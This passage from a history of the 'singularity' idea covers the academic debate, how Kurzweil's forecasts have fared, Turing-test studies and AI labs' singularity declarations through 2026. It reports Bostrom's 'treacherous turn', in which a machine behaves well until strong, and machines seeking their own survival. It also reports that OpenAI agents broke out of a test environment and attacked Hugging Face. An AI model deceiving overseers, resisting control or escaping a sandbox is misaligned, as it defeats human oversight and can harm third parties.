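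The separation also had a disadvantage for the movement. Chalmers, a respected philosopher, had agreed only that superintelligence was likely within centuries, a much weaker claim than Kurzweil's and one that gave donors little reason to hurry. Nor did he promise a good outcome. He wrote that what happens in a world with AI++ may depend largely on what the AI++ values, and for a fuller treatment he referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky had released in 2001. The institute's central concern had thus entered a philosophy journal without Kurzweil's confidence that progress would resolve it.

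Chalmers also took up a question that Kurzweil had left open, whether a person survives a gradual move into a machine. If engineers replace one neuron at a time while the person stays awake, no single replacement interrupts consciousness, so a single stream of consciousness continues throughout. Chalmers was reasonably confident that the same person has it at the end. But the process could take years, hours or seconds, and it is hard to say at what speed it would start to kill the person. He leaned towards thinking that people could survive even an instant transfer, but admitted that there were strong arguments on both sides.

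### The 2012 symposium

In 2010 Chalmers and Uziel Awret, who became the guest editor, planned a symposium on the article at the closing party of a consciousness conference in Tucson. Awret (2012) reports in *Introduction* that they received enough invited and submitted commentaries to fill two issues of the journal. In his reply, a second article called *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted 26 contributions. He judged that about four wholeheartedly supported the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical.

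The table sorts the authors by the fields and opinions Chalmers gave them. It leaves out the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness and whom Chalmers did not place on either side.

| Authors | In favour | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Philosophers | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Six of the eight AI researchers leaned towards a singularity, three years after the AAAI panel had reported overall scepticism. The eight included Kurzweil, Goertzel and Hutter, but none of the panel's 25 members. People who write for a symposium on the singularity are more likely than their colleagues to find it interesting, so the result is not evidence that AI researchers in general had changed their minds.

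Several sceptics objected that a machine would lack something human intelligence needs, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could build these in. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computing system, so a superintelligence could belong to it too.

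Hanson made the unusual objection that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence is rising anyway. IQ scores rise about three points a decade. Chalmers pointed out that this adds only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem that gains might shrink from one machine to the next. Chalmers answered that he had defined each machine in the series as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This is logically correct but leaves open whether such a series of machines can exist, as Chalmers himself said. He thought his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. Awret, however, read another contributor, Igor Aleksander, as arguing that gains in intelligence might bring diminishing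 returns in design.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's Berkeley talks proposed a test of Good's thesis. If people could train a superteacher, better than anyone alive, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anybody expects this, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. A defender of Good has to explain why designing machines is different. Chalmers suggested that teaching might be limited by pupils' brains. Programmers can give a machine more memory and speed, which teachers cannot do for a pupil.

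Chalmers conceded most on evolution, partly because of two sympathetic authors, Bostrom and the Singularity Institute researcher Carl Shulman. Intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if this almost never happens, so their own existence is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers decided to rely mainly on brain simulation instead.

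Among the other contributors, Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a slightly superhuman machine that would prevent anyone from building a more powerful one until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so a more powerful AI would probably exist before the nanny was ready. Shanahan (2012), an AI researcher in London, thought that an AI+ would be even harder to understand than Wittgenstein's imaginary talking lion. Chalmers pointed out that Shanahan's superintelligent beings nevertheless appeared to share his own philosophical views, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly agree with Chalmers.

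### Singularity Hypotheses and the dispute over legitimacy

The computer scientist Amnon Eden tried to organise a debate in a different way. He ran sessions on the singularity at European conferences on computing and philosophy in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. He and three co-editors then produced *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays from the academic publisher Springer. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) describes the book as having parts on superintelligent machines, their risks, enhanced human beings, and criticism. The editors invited known critics to write short rebuttals, which appear after the essays. This was an improvement on Eden's conference sessions, where no participant had argued that people should ignore the risks of AI.

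Eden found the physicist Eric Chaisson's criticism the most powerful. Chaisson accepted that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but saw no reason to think this step more important than earlier increases in complexity in the universe's history. Others in the book called belief in the singularity religious. The editors also reprinted the AAAI findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). A rejoinder to the report argued that the singularity differs from climate change because more and more people will work on it "mostly for happy reasons", much as Kurzweil would have said.

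In a 2016 report, Eden discussed whether the debate was legitimate. An American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for warning about AI, and newspapers illustrated such warnings with pictures from *Terminator*. Eden complained that critics kept attacking the plots of films. Like Yudkowsky, serious authors worried about indifferent machines rather than hateful ones.

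Eden also blamed the word "singularity", which could mean either the arrival of superintelligent machines, usually as a threat, or the enhancement of people, usually as a hope. This distinction explains why Kurzweil and the institute so often seemed to be talking about different things. But Eden made the hopeful version sound safer than his own reasoning allows, because he also wrote that a superintelligence might be lethally indifferent to ordinary people even if it had once been human. His claim that experts mostly agree on when human-level AI will arrive is also doubtful, since he offered no survey, and Chalmers and Kurzweil had published very different dates.

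### How much the field grew

Judging by its publications and meetings, the field was small but grew quickly from almost nothing. Between 2008 and 2012 it gained a special report in an engineering magazine, a yearly conference and journal on AGI, two conference sessions in Europe, a symposium of 26 commentaries and a book of about twenty chapters. The same people did much of this work. Bringsjord, Goertzel, Schmidhuber and Yampolskiy, for example, wrote for both the symposium and *Singularity Hypotheses*. Counting publications therefore overstates how many scholars were involved, just as counting memberships overstated how many people belonged to the early transhumanist groups.

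Part of Chalmers's article reappeared as Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*. In 2016 Awret turned the symposium into a book that opens with the article, and Wiley included it in a philosophy anthology. Springer published a second collection, *The Technological Singularity*, in 2017. The reprints show that teachers and editors found the argument useful, but they are not new research.

The AGI conference continued to meet every year until at least 2025, and its journal was still publishing in the mid-2020s, usually only a handful of papers a year. Both have lasted much longer than the Singularity Summit did under the institute. They have served as places to discuss how to build general intelligence, a subject that now attracts researchers without the word "singularity".

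In Japan, a few people have tried to turn the singularity into an academic discipline. The Japan Society of Singularity Studies, led by the AI educator and inventor Kento Sasano, promotes "singularity studies" as an interdisciplinary field covering AI ethics, AI's effects on society and the redesign of social systems. The society published its textbook's preface online in September 2024 and an introductory lesson that November. Most of the evidence for the field comes from the society itself, and researchers elsewhere already study the same subjects under other names.

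## How Kurzweil's forecasts have turned out

Nobody could check Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 and 2045 when his books came out, so his supporters pointed to his record. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* pointed out that Singularity University and his other ventures depended on his credibility as a forecaster. The best place to examine that record is *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

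### Kurzweil marks his own work

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 forecasts for 2009 in the book. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total. Diamandis, his co-founder at Singularity University, called this a "stunning 86% accuracy rate" in a passage that Dan Luu quotes in *Futurist predictions*, a review of well-known futurists' records. Luu notes that people often repeat the figure.

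Kurzweil called a forecast "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. He defended the category with an example from a film he was making. In 2002 he had bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the film, a computer character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. If that happened, he wrote, he would lose the bet but would still have been much closer to the truth than critics who thought it would take centuries.

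This is a fair reply to someone who thinks a technology will never arrive, but a poor reason to call a late forecast correct, because Kurzweil took up forecasting to get the timing right. A company that built a product for the market of 2009 and had to wait until 2012 could easily go bankrupt in the meantime.

Some of his other marks were generous too. He had forecast that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this entirely correct, citing a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets among his evidence. He had also forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he included the printer on a person's desk. He expected multi-core processors to supply the rest, since he counted each core as a computer.

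Even the number of forecasts is a matter of judgment. Kurzweil had earlier counted only 108 in the same book, according to IEEE Spectrum. He marked 89 of those entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a combined 94 per cent.

### What other graders found

Alex Knapp of Forbes went through Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and found most of them wrong, as The New Atlantis reported. One forecast was that cheaper computing would keep the economy growing, but the American economy shrank by about 2.5 per cent that year.

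Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher who had spoken about AI predictions at the 2012 Summit, organised a larger test. He first assessed ten randomly chosen forecasts himself and judged five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on Less Wrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did.

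According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, so the volunteers compared the statements with the United States of 2011. They had to read each statement as someone in 1999 would have understood it, without giving Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt if it was ambiguous. They also had to ignore how easy a forecast seemed in hindsight.

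A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, marked the same statements but could choose which ones. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. The table compares Kurzweil's own marks with the 2009 results from *Assessing Kurzweil* and the 2019 results from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. "Essentially correct" and "weakly true" both count as true.

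| Graders | Year forecast | Statements | True | Partly true or undecided | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers were not a representative group. One of them, Olivia Schaefer, assessed all 172 statements for 2009, so she made almost a third of the nine volunteers' 531 assessments. But the result hardly changed when Armstrong gave each volunteer equal weight. Some volunteers may have marked a forecast false because they had never heard of the product that fulfilled it, while Kurzweil was tempted to err in his own favour. Even if every undecided answer had been counted as true, his score from the volunteers would have been only 54 per cent.

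It is harder to say whether 42 per cent is a good score. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. His readers asked what score chance would produce, and nobody could say, because no one had marked another forecaster's predictions for the same years in the same way. One reader pointed out that many of the forecasts depend on each other. Someone who expects faster chips can make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, and will probably get them all right or all wrong.

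### Three forecasts, marked strictly and leniently

Kurzweil's marks differ from the volunteers' largely because of how they treated wording, dates and partial credit. Each of these three forecasts for 2009 can pass or fail depending on how a grader treats one of these factors.

| Forecast | Strict mark | Lenient mark |
|---|---|---|
| Most portable computers do not have keyboards | False, because laptops have them | True, because phones, cameras and music players are computers |
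| A top supercomputer performs 20 quadrillion calculations per second | False, because none did in 2009 | Essentially correct, because IBM was building one for 2012 |
| Intelligent roads are in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but local roads are still mostly conventional | One forecast, false | Two forecasts, one false and one true |

A strict grader gives Kurzweil none out of three, and a lenient one gives him three out of four.

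Kurzweil deserves some credit for his forecast about keyboards. He foresaw something like the smartphone, describing portable computers that make phone calls, give directions and access the web. But hardly anyone in 1999 would have called a camera a portable computer.

The supercomputer forecast came true about three years late, so it fails even with the two years of grace Armstrong allowed. The fastest machine of 2009 was more than ten times too slow, but on an exponential curve that is only a small error in the date. Kurzweil preferred to measure the error in years, while a critic he quoted called the same forecast "wildly, laughably wrong".

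Kurzweil's forecast about roads was split into two predictions for grading. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, then wondered why it had counted as two. The second half said that local roads would still be conventional, as they were in 1999. This required little foresight, but it raised the score as much as any other correct statement.

### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's most important forecast, that AI will reach human level by 2029, still has three years to run. He based the date partly on hardware trends and partly on guesswork about software. His test for human-level AI is the Turing test, and in 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on the result. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

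*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules of the bet. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third picks three judges and three people for the computer to compete against. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message for two hours apiece, so a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes two tests by the end of 2029. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

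These terms are stricter than they look, because the machine has to seem at least as human as most of the real people. If the judges could not tell it from a person, ranked the four candidates at random and each called the lowest-ranked one the machine, it would pass both tests in about 56 per cent of trials (9 out of 16). The published rules give the committee no method for combining the results of several trials.

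Kurzweil has rejected a claim that would have supported his own forecast. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil tried it, found it lacking and published the conversation. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

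### Passing in five minutes

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two researchers at the University of California San Diego, made a much better claim that a machine had passed the Turing test. They published the full study as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person.

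Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of games when the researchers had instructed it to behave like a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With only basic instructions to seem human, it won 36 per cent of games. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to check that the judges were not just guessing. Judges picked it in 23 per cent of games, so they could usually tell a person from a poor imitation.

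Because the typical conversation was only eight messages long, Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment of 15-minute games, in which a typical conversation had 22 messages. The newer GPT-5 won 59 per cent of these games, and ELIZA won 17 per cent.

Turing tests usually last five minutes because Turing mentioned that length. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that he mentioned it in a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not in his requirements for passing. Kapor's judges will have two hours with each candidate and need not divide their attention between two conversations. They can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new or work through a long problem with it.

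The judges in the bet may also be better at the task than those in the San Diego study. In that study, the most accurate judges typed something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few people tried either. Kapor or his representative will help choose the judges and could look for people who know such tricks. Jones and Bergen say that researchers still need to test experts and run conversations of an hour or more.

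A Finnish experiment in May 2026 came closer to that length. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than in English, but only 17 of the 36 judges identified the person correctly, while 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were right only 2 of the 23 times they used this clue, because the machine usually wrote the more colloquial answer.

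This is impressive, but each judge asked only about five questions on average. The software also gave the machine the length of the person's answer, so that length would not give it away. With 36 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test on rock climbing in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear, so judges with special knowledge may still have an advantage.

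Users of the forecasting site Metaculus nevertheless favour Kurzweil to win the bet. Barnett (2020) asked them *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 the 525 who had responded gave him an 85 per cent chance of winning.

### How 2029 compares with other forecasts

A machine could win the bet without matching people at most intellectual work. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the San Diego games. They made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions far more often. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is.

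Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on its definition. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, gave a median of 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The report used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

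Metaculus users expected AGI much sooner. In July 2026 they forecast a "weakly general" AI for August 2028 and the first general AI system for October 2032. The latter must also have the robotic skills to assemble a complicated model car.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 is about two decades earlier than the expert panel's and falls between the two dates on Metaculus. The panel may be too cautious, since the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In 2010, even Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040. Kurzweil's date looked extreme then but is now fairly ordinary among hobbyist forecasters.

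### What arrived and what did not

Kurzweil has done best on software that handles language. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noticed that several of his forecasts for 2019 had come true only in the preceding few years, including accurate speech recognition, live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation. The reader doubted that anyone could have predicted these by extrapolating from the methods of 1999. Kurzweil had also expected massively parallel neural networks to be in wide use, a forecast many experts would have dismissed at the time.

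Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting much cheaper, but he overestimated how quickly. He forecast that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this forecast with an expensive Apple desktop and found the desktop about a thousand times slower.

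That comparison is too harsh, because graphics cards gave far more computing for the money. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti cost $1,199 at its launch in 2018 and could perform about 14 trillion ordinary calculations per second. Five of them would have missed Kurzweil's target by a factor of about 280. Each card could perform about 114 trillion of the less precise calculations that neural networks use, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of 35. Kurzweil had expected computing per dollar to double every year or faster. From his starting value for 2000, it had doubled about every 18 months by the first measure and every 14 months by the second.

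The physical technologies are much further behind. The 34 volunteers were unanimous on five statements about 2019, and marked all five false. These were about virtual reality and simulated presence, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images and artificial touch that feels real everywhere on the body. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon chips, no doctor uses the nanobots he described, and gains in life expectancy have slowed.

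If computing keeps getting cheaper at the rates seen since 2000, it will not be as cheap as Kurzweil expected for 2045 until between the mid-2060s and the early 2080s. The delay need not hold back AI, since researchers have produced capable language systems before computing became that cheap.

The merger of people and machines, which Kurzweil now treats as the singularity itself, depends on nanobots and brain interfaces, the kinds of technology he has most often predicted too early. This matters because if he is right about AI in 2029 but decades early about the merger, machines will match people without being part of them for decades, rather than for the few years he expects.

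## AI laboratories take up the idea and then the word, 2010 to 2026

When the Singularity Institute gave up its name, its staff thought the word "singularity" was putting researchers off. The idea had already reached some of the people who would run the leading AI companies. In the 2010s they took up Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's warnings, mostly under other names, and in 2025 and 2026 they returned to the word "singularity".

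### DeepMind, Google and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Legg knew the movement well. He had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines under Marcus Hutter, won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel.

Few investors in 2010 would pay for years of research without a product. Hassabis and Legg thought Thiel might, and they went to that year's Summit partly to meet him. By Hassabis's account, they got about a minute with Thiel at a party at his house. Everyone else there was pitching a company, so Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked about why the bishop and the knight balance each other so well. Thiel, also a strong player, invited him back the next day. His venture fund became DeepMind's first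 big investor, and Tallinn and Musk also invested.

DeepMind shared the institute's fears about AI as well as its donors. In a 2011 interview on Less Wrong, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. He was still trying to build it, much as Yudkowsky had wanted to in 2000. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, the founders asked for a board to oversee the ethics and safety of its work.

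Google had already hired Kurzweil. In 2012 he asked Larry Page to invest in a company based on his book *How to Create a Mind*, and Page persuaded him to develop the idea at Google instead. Kurzweil announced his job as a director of engineering that December, about a week after the institute sold the Summit. His team worked on getting computers to understand language and produced a version of Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. Google was clearly comfortable with his reputation, but his appointment does little to explain its later advances. The movement had a more visible effect on DeepMind, supplying a founder's ideas and the first large investment.

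Altman gave the movement even more credit in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky by then wanted the companies to stop. But his claim about DeepMind fits the other evidence, and as a co-founder of OpenAI he was in a position to know why it began.

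### Bostrom keeps the argument and drops the word

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave these founders a book they could recommend without mentioning Kurzweil. Bostrom explained early on that people had used "singularity" in too many senses and that it had picked up utopian associations, so he would do without it. He kept the intelligence explosion, and described its speed with a simple formula:

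rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once a machine does most of the work on itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear, and if it falls in inverse proportion, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. The formula can't show which of these will happen, but it makes explicit the premise missing from Good's paper, which concerns how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows.

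Much of the rest of the book restates Yudkowsky's concerns for academic readers. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and that machines with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour serves its plans, and stops once it is strong.

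Bostrom based his dates on surveys of experts instead of hardware trends, and concluded that human-level machines would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini doubt that this made his forecast independent of the singularitarians. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and in the more recent survey only 31 per cent of those asked replied. People who already expected AGI were probably more likely to attend and to answer. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, but the argument about goals would be just as worrying if the machines arrived a century later.

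The book became a bestseller, with endorsements from Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The next year he and Altman founded OpenAI with several researchers.

Other executives shared Kurzweil's view but avoided his vocabulary. Fisher and Severini give the example of Suleyman, who had become head of Microsoft's AI division. In *The Coming Wave* (2023) he distanced himself from singularitarianism but still expected exponential growth to continue and become almost impossible to control. In 2021 Altman called much the same belief "Moore's Law for everything".

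### Merging as a precaution

Musk and Altman also took up Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines, but for a different reason. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines through products they would want anyway, and thought this would extend their lives. Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 and told an audience in Dubai the next year that people would have to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman have come to see merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines.

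Altman argued in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and machines should become one team. He thought merging was probably the best available outcome and had already started, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds shape how they feel. He later co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company.

A phone that steers its owner's attention is an odd example of a merger that protects people, because it gives the machine influence over the person. Merging also has to happen before the danger arrives if it is to work as a precaution. AI has improved much faster than brain implants since 2017, which makes Altman's argument weaker.

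### The Gentle Singularity

On 10 June 2025 Altman used the word in the title of an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He argued that the least likely part of the work was over, because researchers had already made the discoveries that led to systems better than people in many ways. He then described several processes that would speed one another up.

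The first was research. Scientists were telling him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and some were using it to do AI research. If that let them do a decade's work in a year or a month, progress would become much faster. He called this a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It was larval because people still did much of the work.

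In the second feedback loop Altman described, AI earned revenue, which paid for data centres, which ran more AI. Next, once people had made the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots could mine, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots and data centres. The cost of intelligence would eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. The newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, accurately described all this as a forecast built from feedback loops that run at the same time.

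Altman called the singularity gentle because people adapt. He expected each new AI ability to amaze people briefly and then become routine. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, he wrote, would think many people today have fake jobs, yet those jobs feel important to the people who do them. He also wrote that an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is one smooth curve.

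Altman describes Kurzweil's accelerating change but uses the term "event horizon", Yudkowsky's name for the unpredictable kind of singularity. Nobody could foresee what comes after a real event horizon, yet Altman predicted systems with original insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. A smooth exponential curve also cannot show that anyone has passed a special point.

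Altman's essay quickly reached people who had followed the subject for decades. The day after it appeared, John Clark (2025) copied it to two mailing lists, one with an address beginning "extro", much as J. R. Molloy had reposted Kurzweil's essay to the extropians in 2001. Kahn (2025) reported a heated debate on social media in *Past the event horizon?* and thought new research supported Altman.

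Others disputed that the singularity would be gentle. thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for sharing his views and then argued that things will very clearly not be fine by default. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described the essay's main thesis as AI being "all upside". That is too harsh, since Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem, getting AI to pursue what people really want over the long term, before anyone made superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he gave no reason to expect that they would solve it in time. The smooth progress he described would make the change easier to get used to, as Danny Hillis had told Bill Joy, but it has no bearing on which goals the machines will pursue.

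Musk used a different phrase in July 2025, when he said at the launch of the Grok 4 model that people were living through an "intelligence Big Bang". According to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"*, he compared AI to a child genius who will outsmart its parents but can still learn good values from them.

### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 executives started to say outright that the singularity had begun. Few defined the term, so the last column of the table gives, for each statement, the closest of the three meanings Yudkowsky distinguished in 2007.

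| When | Who | Statement | Nearest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk | "we have entered the singularity" | Unclear |
| July | Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Accelerating change |
| July | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Unclear |
| August | Patrick and John Collison | The world entered it on 1 January | Accelerating change |
| October | Jack Clark | "The singularity is here" | Accelerating change, driven by feedback |
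| By November | Demis Hassabis | "in the foothills of the singularity" | Unclear, but only the beginning |
| November | Elon Musk | "Welcome to the Singularity" | Superhuman intelligence, and so Vinge's event horizon |

Altman made his statement on a podcast in late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said that the singularity would be hugely positive and that he had begun to think about what to do next. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that if the singularity is gradual, as Altman describes it, people could treat every new ability of AI as another sign that it has arrived. This makes his claim very hard to disprove.

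The Collison brothers run Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses. In their letter to investors, they admitted that "singularity" was a fuzzy and perhaps overworked term, but they had unusual data on new businesses. Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies formed through its incorporation service had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year, its biggest jump ever. The typical business that joined in 2026 was also earning 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

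That last figure is the most impressive, because an influx of beginners would normally lower the average. A separate analysis of census data found 20 per cent more one-person firms than in 2025 and hardly any growth in larger ones, which suggests that AI lets people run a business without hiring anyone. Still, one company's customers are a poor sample of the economy, and a year of very fast growth is not evidence that growth will keep getting faster.

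Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most careful version in a lecture to finance officials in Bangkok on 17 October. He said the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he described a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these allow better AI. Reports differ on what he meant by "singularity". Kahn writes that Clark quoted Vinge and meant science moving faster than people can follow, while Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes it as AI development outpacing human control.

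Clark also presented a scenario by Anthropic's economists in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to $44 trillion in 2030. He admitted that it sounded outlandish. Growth would be about 9 per cent a year, extraordinary for a rich country, but the economy would still take nearly eight years to double. Robin Hanson had thought superhuman machines might make it double every month. So even a scenario that Anthropic's economists consider extreme falls far short of the economic singularity people were discussing in 2008.

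Most of these statements use "singularity" for a time when change is too fast for people to keep up. Marc Stiegler defined it that way in a 1989 magazine story, but his definition leaves out the superhuman minds central to Vinge's idea. Musk's post of 22 November did refer to superhuman intelligence. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes it as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." He was replying to a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree about a mathematical proof. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he neither named the superintelligent model nor offered specific evidence.

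### The Riemann proof

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, tests each step against the basic rules of logic. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

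Such a check shows only that the code proves the statement it contains, so people also have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools found that the statement matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. By early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not decided whether to pay. Its president said the rules dated from before AI.

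There was more evidence of this kind. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems. Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely on its own, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so Claude had to turn their proof into code with no gaps, which took 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results.

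Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, thought the Riemann proof showed that "superintelligence is arriving". Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his argument that proving the hypothesis is harder than almost anything people do in other fields, so a lack of intelligence can no longer be what holds AI back in those fields. He called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" in comparison. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes him as saying that the remaining obstacles are specialised knowledge, "plumbing, and experimentation".

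Those obstacles may be large. In mathematics, a machine can try a huge number of arguments and use a checker to learn quickly and cheaply which ones work. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow. An AI researcher has to train a model to find out whether a new method is better, which takes months and a great deal of money for the largest models. A more intelligent researcher would run fewer failed experiments, but each experiment would take just as long.

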